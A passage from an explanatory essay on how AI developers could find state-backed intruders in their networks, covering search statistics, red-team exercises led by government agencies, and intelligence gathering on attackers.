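| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 14% |
| 3 | 3% | 9% |
| 5 | 1% | 7% |

Repeating the search soon stops helping in the third column, because even an unlimited number of clean searches would leave a 7% chance that an intruder is still there. To lower that chance, the developer has to look in new places or use a different method. A long pause helps only if the developer uses the extra months to do this.

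The developer can test its searches by hiring a red team to break in and hide, then checking whether its own staff find the team. The IFP essay proposes quarterly exercises of this kind, led by the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command. The testers would use previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and employees' login details, because commercial testers can't imitate the methods of a leading state.

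Even good test results would leave some doubt, because a team that misses one intruder in five still has an 11% chance of finding ten out of ten test intrusions. Quarterly exercises with one intrusion each would take two and a half years to produce ten results, although a developer could run several at once.

Intelligence agencies can also find intrusions by spying on the attackers. They may see that a foreign service has a developer's passwords or internal documents, which would reveal an intrusion that the developer's own search had missed. The IFP essay calls for a dedicated effort to collect such evidence, and for faster security clearances so that companies' staff can see it. Without those clearances, a developer might spend a whole pause searching for an intruder that its government already knew about.
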